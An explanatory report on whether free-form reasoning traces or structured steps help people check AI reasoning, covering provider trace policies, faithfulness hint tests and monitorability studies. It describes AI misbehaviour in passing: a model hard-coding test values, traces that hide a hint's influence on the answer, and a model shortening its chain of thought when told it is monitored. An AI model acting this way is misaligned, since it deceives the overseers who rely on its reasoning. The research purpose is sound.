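# Free-form chain of thought or structured reasoning steps: which helps people check AI reasoning

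## What is a reasoning trace, and how can one tell whether it helps the person reading it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model takes in all the text so far, computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models.

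A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers showed in 2022 that models solve more arithmetic and logic problems when they write out intermediate steps, and that adding "let's think step by step" to the request often gets them to do so. AI companies have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write such text routinely. A reasoning trace is a reasoning model's full free-form chain of thought, including its false starts and rechecks. According to OpenAI's guide for software developers, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Ten thousand tokens of English fill about 25 pages of a book.

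Reasoning traces began as a way to get better answers from a model. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) points out that readers now treat them as explanations from which to judge whether an answer is correct and trustworthy, while researchers still score them mostly by their effect on the model's accuracy. Free-form text may be a poor tool for helping readers make that judgment. One alternative is to lay the reasoning out in steps that each state an intent and the constraints the result must meet. Choosing between the two takes evidence about readers, which is easy to misread without checking what the readers saw and what the researchers measured.

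### Four texts a reader may see

Suppose someone asks an AI model for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The answer is 21. The reasoning trace might contain a restatement of the question, an abandoned attempt to factor 1071, a repeated division that gives 21, and the same division run again as a check.

A trace summary is a shorter version of the trace, usually written by another model, that the reader sees instead. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to its reasoning models, includes a summary for this request. The summary names the Euclidean algorithm, shows three divisions and gives 21. If the model tried anything else, the summary omits it.

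A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is reached. Given the answer 21, a model can write a fluent paragraph on why 21 is right. It could do nearly as well for 7, which also divides both numbers but is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1 answered exam questions and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations. V3's explanations therefore cannot be a record of how R1 reached its answers.

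Structured steps are reasoning laid out in labelled parts of fixed kinds, such as a plan, a subproblem, a claim or a check. For the same request, there might be a plan (divide repeatedly until nothing remains), three numbered divisions, and a check (21 × 51 = 1071 and 21 × 22 = 462). An intent-and-constraint step also includes its purpose and the conditions its result must satisfy. Here the purpose is to find the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. The conditions are that it leaves no remainder in either case and that the two quotients have no common factor above 1. A reader can test those conditions on 21, 51 and 22 without following the divisions.

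The word "structured" refers only to the text's layout. A model may write structured steps before it answers, or a second model may rewrite a finished trace as structured steps. Rewritten steps have the same status as a summary of the trace, because their tidiness may come entirely from the second model.

### What the providers show at the end of 2026

The three largest American providers give customers at most a summary of the reasoning trace. Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude, has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and on the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens of models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and sends a summary only on request. According to Google's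 *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, developers must switch summaries on, and the summary is the only readable reasoning the API returns. All three companies also return an encrypted version of the reasoning that nobody outside the company can read. The developer's software can send it back so that the model continues where it left off.

Those terms apply to developers. Palod and colleagues report that all three companies show the public what appears to be a summary of the trace. Someone posting in Google's name in *Massive Regression*, a thread on the company's developer forum, defended the summaries in the Gemini app on the ground that very few people read the model's thoughts there. If that is right, most users don't read traces, so an experiment that pays participants to read one shows what traces can do only for people who look at them.

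The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, returns the chain of thought from its V4 models in a field next to the answer, and its *Thinking Mode* describes this as the default behaviour. Anyone who runs a model with freely downloadable parameters on their own machines can also read everything the model generates. Experiments on raw traces therefore rely on such models. Palod and colleagues chose DeepSeek R1 because they could get its actual trace, which was not available from the closed models.

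The practice of withholding the raw text began at about the same time as commercial reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the ChatGPT interface showed some details of the reasoning but not the raw tokens. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison called the policy a big step backwards for people who need to know how a model handled their prompt. Anthropic initially returned the full thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet but replaced it with a summary in the Claude 4 models, according to the Amazon Web Services guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

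The companies' reasons for withholding raw traces have little to do with readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, explains that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. A finding that raw traces help people catch errors would not address either concern. Structured steps might raise these concerns less, since a provider could in principle release them without the trace.

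### Legible, faithful, monitorable

People who say that a trace is "transparent" may have any of three properties in mind.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a text and check it. The three-division summary above is highly legible because anyone with a calculator can confirm each line in a minute.

Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects what determined the model's answer. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and mentions that a professor favours option C. The model answers C because of that remark, but writes a derivation of C without mentioning the professor. The derivation is legible and may even be valid, but it is unfaithful because it omits the reason the model chose C.

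Monitorability is how well a reader, human or machine, can detect a given behaviour from what it is shown. Suppose a model must write a program that passes some tests, and in the middle of 6,000 rambling words it writes that the tests check only two values and that it will hard-code both. Few people would call the trace legible, but a reader looking for cheating can find that line, so the cheating is monitorable. Monitorability always depends on the behaviour and the reader. A patient programmer might catch a line that a hurried customer would miss. Evidence for one of these properties does not carry over to another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the two properties in its title.

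Experiments with people mostly examine legibility and whether readers catch errors. Lim and colleagues state that they do not treat traces as faithful records of the model's computation. They do not need to, because a division error is still an error even if the division played no part in producing the answer. However, a reader who wants to know why the model behaved as it did needs the trace to be faithful.

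### Who is reading

An ordinary user wants to know whether to act on one answer. The user usually has a few seconds or minutes and sees at most a summary of the reasoning. Users often turn to the model because the problem is too hard or tedious to do alone.

An evaluator grades outputs in bulk, for example to compare two models or to produce training data. Evaluators may have a reference answer, which makes the final answer easy to grade. They need the text to show where the reasoning went wrong, because a grade on the specific step that failed is more useful than one on the whole output.

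A safety reviewer looks for misconduct, such as a model cheating on a test, hiding what it did or working towards something nobody asked for. The model's answer may be correct even when it has misbehaved. Misconduct is also presumably rare, so the reviewer has to read many traces to find one that shows it. Reviewers outside the company that runs the model generally don't have the raw trace, though those inside may.

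A format that suits one of these people may fail another. Labelled steps with a check at the end could save an evaluator time but leave out a stray remark about hard-coding the tests, which is what a safety reviewer most needs to see. Most experiments put participants in the user's position, or somewhere between the user's and the evaluator's, so applying their results to safety review requires an additional argument.

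### The measures

Six measures cover most of what experimenters record.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Of the faulty traces, the share that the reader flags as faulty |
| False-alarm rate | Of the correct traces, the share that the reader flags as faulty |
| Localization | Of the faulty traces, the share in which the reader names the step where the mistake lies |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | Of the wrong answers, the share that the reader judges to be right |
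| Calibration | How closely a reader's confidence matches how often that reader is right |
| Stated preference | Which format readers say they like, trust or find helpful |

Locating an error is a stricter test than detecting one, since a person can flag a faulty trace for a bad reason. Lim and colleagues therefore had participants point to the faulty step and then pick the type of error from five options. The actual error was always an incorrect calculation or an incorrect premise. The other three options, such as a missing step or irrelevant reasoning, were included to identify participants who only had a vague sense that something was wrong.

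Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and it is usually measured as the share of wrong answers that people accept. Detection concerns errors in the trace, which may cancel out and still lead to a right answer. Palod and colleagues also report a related measure called false trust, which is the share of answers a person judged to be right that were actually wrong. Its denominator is the answers judged right rather than all the wrong answers, so it depends heavily on how many wrong answers the experimenters included.

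Papers also differ in what they mean by "calibration". In the strict sense, people are calibrated if they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Lim and colleagues use "trust calibration" more loosely, to mean whether people's trust fits the evidence on the screen. Palod and colleagues at one point treat a group as better calibrated when it accepts close to half of the answers, because half were right, but a person who decided by coin toss would also meet that standard.

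### A worked example

Suppose two people read the same 100 traces. Reader A catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Reader B is more suspicious, and catches 90% of the faulty ones but wrongly flags 50% of the good ones.

If 20 of the 100 are faulty, A catches 16 of them and passes 72 of the 80 good ones, for 88 correct judgements. B catches 18 but passes only 40 of the good ones, for 58. If 90 are faulty, A catches 72 and passes 9 of the 10 good ones, for 81, while B catches 81 and passes 5, for 86. B now scores higher, even though each reader catches faulty ones and passes good ones at the same rates as before.

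| Faulty traces in 100 | A judges correctly | B judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88 | 58 |
| 50 | 85 | 70 |
| 80 | 82 | 82 |
| 90 | 81 | 86 |

The two readers could equally be two groups in an experiment, one that saw format A and one that saw format B. The study's ranking of the formats could then reverse solely because the share of faulty traces changed. False trust, the share of accepted traces that are faulty, changes even more. With 20 faulty traces, reader A accepts 76 traces, of which 4 (about 5%) are faulty. With 90 faulty traces, reader A accepts 27, of which 18 (67%) are faulty.

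Overall accuracy also treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. With 20 faulty traces in 100, B misses two fewer errors than A but raises 32 more false alarms, so B is the better reader only if one missed error does more harm than 16 false alarms. That might be true when approving a drug dose, but not when proofreading homework. The tradeoff is worse for a safety reviewer. Among 10,000 traces with 10 cases of misconduct, A would find 8 and wrongly flag 999 other traces, while B would find 9 and wrongly flag 4,995.

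A study that reports the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately lets readers redo these calculations for their own situation. The gap between the two rates (70 points for A, 40 for B) roughly measures how well someone tells good traces from bad, and calculating it doesn't require the share of errors. Even this assumes that people's rates stay the same when that share changes, which they may not. A participant who has just found three faulty traces in a row will probably read the fourth with more suspicion than a user whose chatbot has been right all week.

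### Why preference is a poor stand-in for performance

Asking people which format they prefer is easy, and the result matters to a company that wants its product used. But preference ratings have a basic flaw as evidence of how well people can check the reasoning, because participants give them without knowing which answers were wrong. A person who accepted a wrong answer because the explanation was convincing has no reason to rate that explanation lower.

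Researchers studying older AI systems faced this problem well before reasoning models existed. Those systems typically produced a label or a recommendation and explained it with highlighted words, a rule or a few similar cases. Researchers often evaluated such explanations by asking people how much they trusted or liked them, or by having people guess the system's output instead of making a real decision with its help. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues found that neither shortcut predicted how well people did on the actual decisions.

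Bansal and colleagues asked in 2021 whether a person and an AI system together do better than either alone when the system explains its recommendations. Explanations made people agree with the system more often, whether or not it was correct, according to Palod and colleagues' account of the result. In any test where the system is mostly right, this rise in agreement looks like success. Researchers can see the harm only if they count the wrong recommendations separately, as Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2022. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that displaying confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's actual reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate.

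People can even prefer designs that help them less. Also in 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried designs that made people think before they relied on the system, for instance by having them commit to their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance. But people do not enjoy being made to put effort into checking, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

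Later work focused on the effort of checking an AI system's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh this effort against the benefit of checking, and tested the idea with mazes for which an AI system proposed a way out. Explanations did reduce overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze oneself. In 2024, Fok and Weld argued more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations do not.

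This condition is more useful for comparing reasoning formats than any preference score, because it predicts when structure should help. A labelled step helps if it makes a claim easier to check, as the quotients 51 and 22 do for the greatest common divisor. If the labels only make the page look orderly, people may prefer it without catching more errors, and they may catch fewer if the orderliness reassures them.

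The same split between ratings and results has turned up with language models. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw a one-sided post-hoc explanation rated it helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who saw a raw reasoning trace. Yet people with the explanation judged 58.3% of answers correctly, against 60.4% for people with the trace, so the format rated more helpful gave no advantage. Within the trace group, judgements were right 55.8% of the time when the participant had found the trace helpful and 66.7% when the participant had not. This does not show that unhelpful traces improve judgement, because a person who already believes the answer may call the trace helpful for that reason, and the traces rated unhelpful in this study mostly belonged to wrong answers. Still, the helpfulness ratings could not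 have been used to pick the format that best supported judgement.

### Planted errors, and readers who could solve the problem anyway

Measuring localization requires knowing where each error is, so Lim and colleagues inserted the errors themselves. They had GPT-5 solve 140 candidate problems in six formats each, kept the problems with correct final answers in all six, and then resampled until they had 27. They put errors into nine of these problems, one per trace, and checked each error by hand, which gave 42 faulty traces. Natural mistakes would have been hard to match across formats, since a model that makes a mistake in one format may make it at a different point in another, or not at all.

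Planting errors makes the test less realistic. A planted error sits in a trace that was sound before, so it may clash with the lines around it and be easier to notice. When a model makes a mistake by itself, the later steps tend to build on it, and the trace can remain quite consistent. Problems that a model solves in all six formats are also likely to be relatively easy, whereas people most need help with the hard ones. Planted errors are good for comparing formats under equal conditions, but they are a weak basis for estimating how many real mistakes people would catch.

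Palod and colleagues instead used natural errors, wrong answers that DeepSeek R1 had given to questions from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. They fixed the share of errors by showing each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. They reasoned that with a nearly perfect model, people who trust everything would be right most of the time, and every type of explanation would look fine. The even split makes differences between explanations easier to see, but the error rate is well above what most users of a current model would meet on everyday questions.

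They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but, in most cases, not enough to solve the question. People who can solve a problem can check the answer by solving it, so the explanation hardly matters to them. Consistent with this, among participants who said they already knew the solution, those shown only the answer did best, with 80.0% of judgements correct. Among participants who said they could not solve the problem, those shown only the answer did worst, at 46.7%. This reversal is large, but the subgroups are small because each condition had only 25 people.

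By contrast, a third of the problems that Lim and colleagues used were primary-school arithmetic word problems. Most adults can solve those unaided, so a participant who finds the planted error may have worked out the answer independently and noticed that it didn't match the trace. This is a legitimate way to check a trace, and evaluators often use it, but it isn't available to a user who asked the model because they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

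## Why are free-form reasoning traces hard for people to check?

People who cannot solve a problem themselves have to check the trace line by line. Several features of free-form traces make this hard, and most of them appear even in very short traces. Suppose a hall has 18 rows of 24 seats. The owner keeps a sixth of all the seats for staff, and 35 of the other seats are broken. Someone asks a model how many seats can go on sale. The trace below is invented, but reasoning models write similarly.

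> 18 rows of 24, so 18 × 24 = 422. Wait, let me check that. 18 × 20 = 360 and 18 × 4 = 72, so 432. OK. A sixth go to staff, 432 / 6 = 72, which leaves 360. Now the broken ones. Alternatively, take the broken ones off first: 432 − 35 = 397, and a sixth of that is... no, the sixth is of all the seats. Going back, 360 − 35 = 335. Wait, let me check that. 360 − 30 = 330 and 330 + 5 = 335. OK. So 335 seats.

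The correct answer is 325. The trace contains two slips, 422 and 335, and nearly the same text follows each: "Wait, let me check that", two smaller calculations, and "OK". The first check catches the slip, but the second adds 5 where it should subtract 5 and gets the same wrong number again. The wording doesn't distinguish the mistake the model fixed from the one it kept, so a reader has to redo the arithmetic, including the arithmetic inside the checks, to find the second.

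### Length

Free-form traces are long, which makes them slow to check. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, or about 156 per trace. Of these, 1,171 made a checkable claim. The rest were announcements of the next step or comments on progress. An average trace therefore held about 90 checkable claims, and a reader who spent 20 seconds on each would need half an hour. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found even longer traces from a small reasoning model working on mathematics problems, with hundreds of steps and sometimes more than 1,000.

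When a trace is long, people skim or give up. Those who read all of it are also more likely to see an error where there is none. Suppose a careful reader wrongly doubts one sound claim in 100. If each doubt is independent, the reader has about a 60% chance of doubting at least one claim in a trace of 90 sound claims. A reader who rejects any trace with an apparent error would then reject most error-free traces of that length.

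### Dead ends and repeated checks

In the hall example, the number 397 belongs to an approach that the model drops half a sentence later. In a long trace, the model can pursue an approach for many paragraphs before abandoning it, and a reader may check all of them before learning that the answer doesn't depend on them.

Free-form traces don't always mark where a line of reasoning ends. Chen and colleagues describe a DeepSeek R1 trace for a question about the New York Yankees baseball player who drew the most walks in 1977. The model gathered facts about one candidate, Roy White, then moved on without comparing him with the others. At that point, a reader can't tell whether the model has ruled him out or left him out by mistake.

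Dead ends also make it unclear what counts as an error. DeltaBench, the source of the 13 traces, doesn't mark some mistakes that a trace later corrects, while Chen and colleagues had their annotators mark those too. Flagging 422 in the hall trace is therefore correct by Chen and colleagues' standard but a false alarm by DeltaBench's.

Rechecks lengthen the trace and can also give readers false confidence. Another of the traces, 97 steps long, works through a calculation digit by digit. The model writes that it must borrow one from the thousands, but it never lowers the thousands digit. It later gets impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and adjusts earlier digits each time. Some of these repairs succeed, but the final answer still depends on the original mistake, which a person skimming the trace could miss after seeing the model correct itself so often.

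### Which earlier result, and which steps matter

Steps in a trace often use results from much earlier with no indication of where they came from. The hall trace subtracts 35 from 360, which has already appeared twice, first as 18 × 20 and then as the number of seats left for the public. Only the second is relevant. The number 72 also has two meanings. A reader can sort this out in a trace of a few lines, but in one of 150 sentences they have to either search back or trust the number.

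Trusting a free-form trace is risky because the model can drop a caveat when it repeats a claim. In the baseball trace, the model first gives some statistics and marks them as uncertain. Later steps restate them as fact, although the model has found no new evidence. Anyone who checks only the later steps will miss the caveat.

People also seem to be poor at telling how the steps of a trace depend on one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked participants which step had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The question was about what affected the model's text, which may differ from what the argument logically requires, so a person could do badly on it and still follow the argument.

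Finally, free-form traces don't mark the steps that the conclusion depends on. The answer in the hall trace depends on four calculations: the total number of seats, the staff's sixth, the remainder and the last subtraction. These look just like the other steps. Du and colleagues give a real example from a geometry problem. One step raises a possible error in the problem setup, and a later one raises a possible error in the coordinates of point A. To measure each step's effect, the researchers had the model continue 50 times from each point in the trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The first step made no difference, but the second exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the answer, which was correct, from about 52% to about 94%.

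In the answers of a small Qwen model, only about 2% of steps clearly changed those chances by more than ten percentage points. The other steps may still matter to a reader, because a step can be essential to the argument and leave the chances unchanged if the model would have got there anyway. But the geometry example shows that two steps can read alike and differ greatly in what they contribute.

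### Nine experienced users and a faulty trace

Chen and colleagues surveyed nine people online before designing a tool to help diagnose errors in reasoning traces. The participants were between 21 and 31 years old, and most were researchers or developers. They rated their familiarity with reasoning models at 6.7 out of 7 on average, and eight said they looked at traces sometimes or often. Each participant read an example trace that contained errors and tried to understand it, identify the wrong steps, and work out what had caused the errors.

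The readers checked traces in different ways. One began by asking whether the model's plan was reasonable, another checked the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. The plan in the hall trace is sound, so a reader who judged the plan would find nothing wrong. A reader who checked the results would look at 432, 360 and 335, and would find the mistake by recalculating the last one. A reader who looked for repetition would find the trace's two checks but would still have to work out which one had failed.

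Three participants complained that the trace was too long or had no summary. Four said they couldn't follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions, which the researchers connect with self-corrections, branches and later revisions. One of the four also described abrupt jumps between statements. To check a claim, participants searched the web or compared the claim with what they already knew. One wanted a tool that would go through each step and flag possible errors.

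The study reports what nine people found difficult about checking one trace, but not how many of its errors they found. Still, even these people, who knew reasoning models well, had no settled method. Ordinary users, with less practice and less time, are unlikely to do better.

### Ratings of raw traces

In a larger study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people in the United States how easy different kinds of reasoning text were to follow. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each participant saw five questions, each with a list of dated facts about a person, followed by the model's answer and some reasoning. One question, for example, was which other position Gilbert Collard held while serving in the European Parliament.

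Four groups of 25 people saw different kinds of reasoning for the same five questions. One group read raw DeepSeek R1 traces. A second read summaries of those traces and a third read post-hoc explanations, both written by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth read short "correct traces" that a rule-based procedure assembled from the dataset. Each of these had two sentences, one naming the type of overlap in time and one quoting the relevant fact, so they were the closest in the study to structured steps.

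After each example, participants rated statements about the reasoning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end they rated the mental demand, effort and frustration of the task, also from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | Raw R1 trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
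| It helped me understand why the model concluded as it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces did worst on every measure. They were rated significantly lower than every other format for predictability, comprehensibility, interpretability and faithfulness. The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain. Bhambri and colleagues call the scores medians, but the median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.46, so these are presumably averages. They also found no significant difference in mental demand between raw traces and either summaries or explanations, which is odd because the scores differ by more than 1.7 points.

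The raw traces in this study were short. The one about Collard is a single paragraph of about 320 words, and much of it goes back and forth over whether one position or two would answer the question. The matching correct trace has about 40 words, so length may explain much of the difference. Tone probably explains little, because the post-hoc explanation for the same question is about 200 words in the same chatty first person, and people rated explanations well. A trace of 156 sentences is presumably even more tiring to read than these short ones.

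All these figures are ratings, and nobody in the study had to judge an answer or find a mistake. The ratings are also not a very good measure of completeness. Correct traces scored highest for having no major gaps, yet the correct trace about Collard leaves out when he entered the European Parliament. A reader needs that date to confirm the overlap and must look it up in the list of facts. Correct traces also scored highest for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, even though a rule-based procedure wrote them.

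### What is good for training is not what people find clear

The researchers also fine-tuned four small models (trained them further) on the four kinds of text. The models had between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Raw R1 traces produced the most accurate answers in three of the four models, and the correct traces that people had rated highly were among the least effective. A developer who cares only about accuracy would have reason to train on the text that people found hardest to follow.

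A longer account of the work, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026 and also tested whether the traces need to be correct. Bhambri and colleagues trained some copies of a model on correct two-sentence traces and others on deliberately wrong ones, always followed by the right answer. On the questions about overlapping dates, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 63.9% correctly when trained on wrong traces and 52.9% when trained on correct ones. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed a small difference in the other direction, with 79.3% after training on wrong traces and 82.0% after training on correct ones.

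The paper reports that correct traces and correct answers often did not occur together. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. On one set of simple reading-comprehension questions, the answer was right but the trace was wrong in 71.5% of cases. Checking every step of a trace therefore does not show whether the answer is right, even if the check finds an error.

It is unclear how far this applies to large reasoning models. Training a model on wrong traces with right answers teaches it not to rely on the trace, and these questions were easy enough to answer without one. In a long calculation, the model usually needs its intermediate results. The researchers also judged the traces strictly. In one example, the model quotes the right fact but labels the overlap "equal" instead of "during", so that part of the trace counts as wrong, though a human reader might well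 accept it.

### Odd and compressed wording

Some traces also contain sentences that don't make sense. OpenAI's o3 model learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A reader cannot check such a phrase, or even tell whether it is private shorthand or noise. It is unclear how common the problem is. According to the April 2026 post *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, researchers have observed it in OpenAI's models but have had trouble reproducing it in open models, and using a model to detect it has limitations.

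In the broadest measurement, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found very little illegibility. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the raw traces of five models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on difficult problems. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, with DeepSeek R1 at 99.2%, and no trace scored below 50%. R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and the grader marked some traces down for being "repetitive and circular" or convoluted.

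The 99.2% score and the middling ratings that people gave R1 don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different tasks and different definitions of legibility. Emmons and colleagues graded whether a person could understand the text and took off no points for length or wrong turns, so a trace could earn full marks while presenting most of the obstacles described above. They also graded only traces that ended in correct answers, so the scores leave out the traces that readers most need to check.

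In March 2026, OpenAI similarly described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, though it warned that this could change. The article's experiments tested only whether models could follow instructions about their own chain of thought, such as writing entirely in lowercase or avoiding certain words. None of the frontier models did so more than 15.4% of the time. This suggests that models would struggle to disguise their reasoning from a monitor, but it doesn't show that a person could read a whole trace and find a mistake in it.

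By September, OpenAI had reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Gizmodo, the company's safety documentation described a "substantial decrease" and added that Astra could shorten its chain of thought disproportionately when told that a monitor was present.

A shorter trace isn't necessarily easier to check. The hall trace could shrink to "432, −72, −35, so 335", which takes two seconds to read but leaves the reader to work out what 72 stands for. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models incomplete traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how well they could finish the tasks. Traces from the best-performing models and from the most efficient ones helped least. The readers were models, so the result is only suggestive for people, but it gives some reason to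 doubt that shortening traces would be enough to fix the problem.

Future traces may also leave out more of a model's reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as OpenAI and others build more intelligent systems.

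## Does a readable trace show how the model reached its answer?

A trace that a person can follow line by line may still be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. A model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down, and it can write steps that have no effect on the answer. Careful reading reveals neither problem, so researchers test faithfulness by experiment. They plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it, or they delete or alter steps and see whether the answer changes. They also try to work out the answer from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally for each token) before the answer appears in the text.

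### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong option.

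In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with freely downloadable parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. Young counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. There were 10,276 of these across the five kinds of hint that added text to the question. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace openly relied on the hint. Young also searched the trace and the final answer for keywords such as "professor".

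| Model | Trace openly relies on the hint | Keywords in the trace | Keywords in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
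| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 87.5% | 28.6% |

The four models not listed scored between 56.3% and 62.8% on the first measure. R1's rate is almost double the 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how the term is defined. For the professor hint, a second method that counted phrases such as "the professor believes" gave 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4's judgements gave 53.9%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's view as a reason for their answer. Someone reading such a trace could easily conclude that the model had set the professor's view aside.

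Most users don't see the raw trace, so the last column matters most to them. GPT-OSS-120B used the hint's keywords in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the trace anyway.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can omit a hint and still be faithful. A trace compresses a lot of computation into a short text, so one that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they gave models a larger budget for generating text, the hint appeared in up to 90% of cases in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the trace. For example, a professor's remark might lead the model to examine option C first and write steps that favour it. Those steps would contribute to the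 answer, but a reader wouldn't learn that the remark had prompted them.

### Deleting and altering steps

Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models in 2023 by cutting their chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the model still answers 12 after the step 144 = 12 × 12 is deleted from an explanation of √144. The model may never have used the step, or it may have used it but been able to manage without it. A changed answer is therefore clearer evidence of whether the model used a step than an unchanged one.

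The resampling test described earlier, in which a model continues many times from each point in a trace, measures the effect of every step. Du and colleagues also trained several language models to pick out the influential steps from the text alone. They then looked at the 0.5% of steps that each of the stronger models rated most important. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of these steps were influential, close to the maximum of about 61% that noise in the measurements allowed. In traces that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% were, although the maximum was about 72%. Influential steps may be easier to identify in traces with wrong answers partly because they are often the steps that state the answer.

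The same researchers used resampling to study the effect of a hint. They gave a small Qwen model 100 anecdotes whose writers most people considered to be in the wrong. Suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong raised the share of answers with that verdict from 37% to 95%. It also reduced the share of traces containing at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, from 58% to 15%. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but in most cases the suggestion had already determined the answer.

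### Finding the answer before the model writes it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its activations. They applied it at points throughout the traces of DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text up to each point and name the answer if the text had indicated one.

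On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe was highly accurate from the start of the trace, well before the text indicated an answer. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text-only reader improved at almost the same rate for R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, a gap between the two remained on these questions too.

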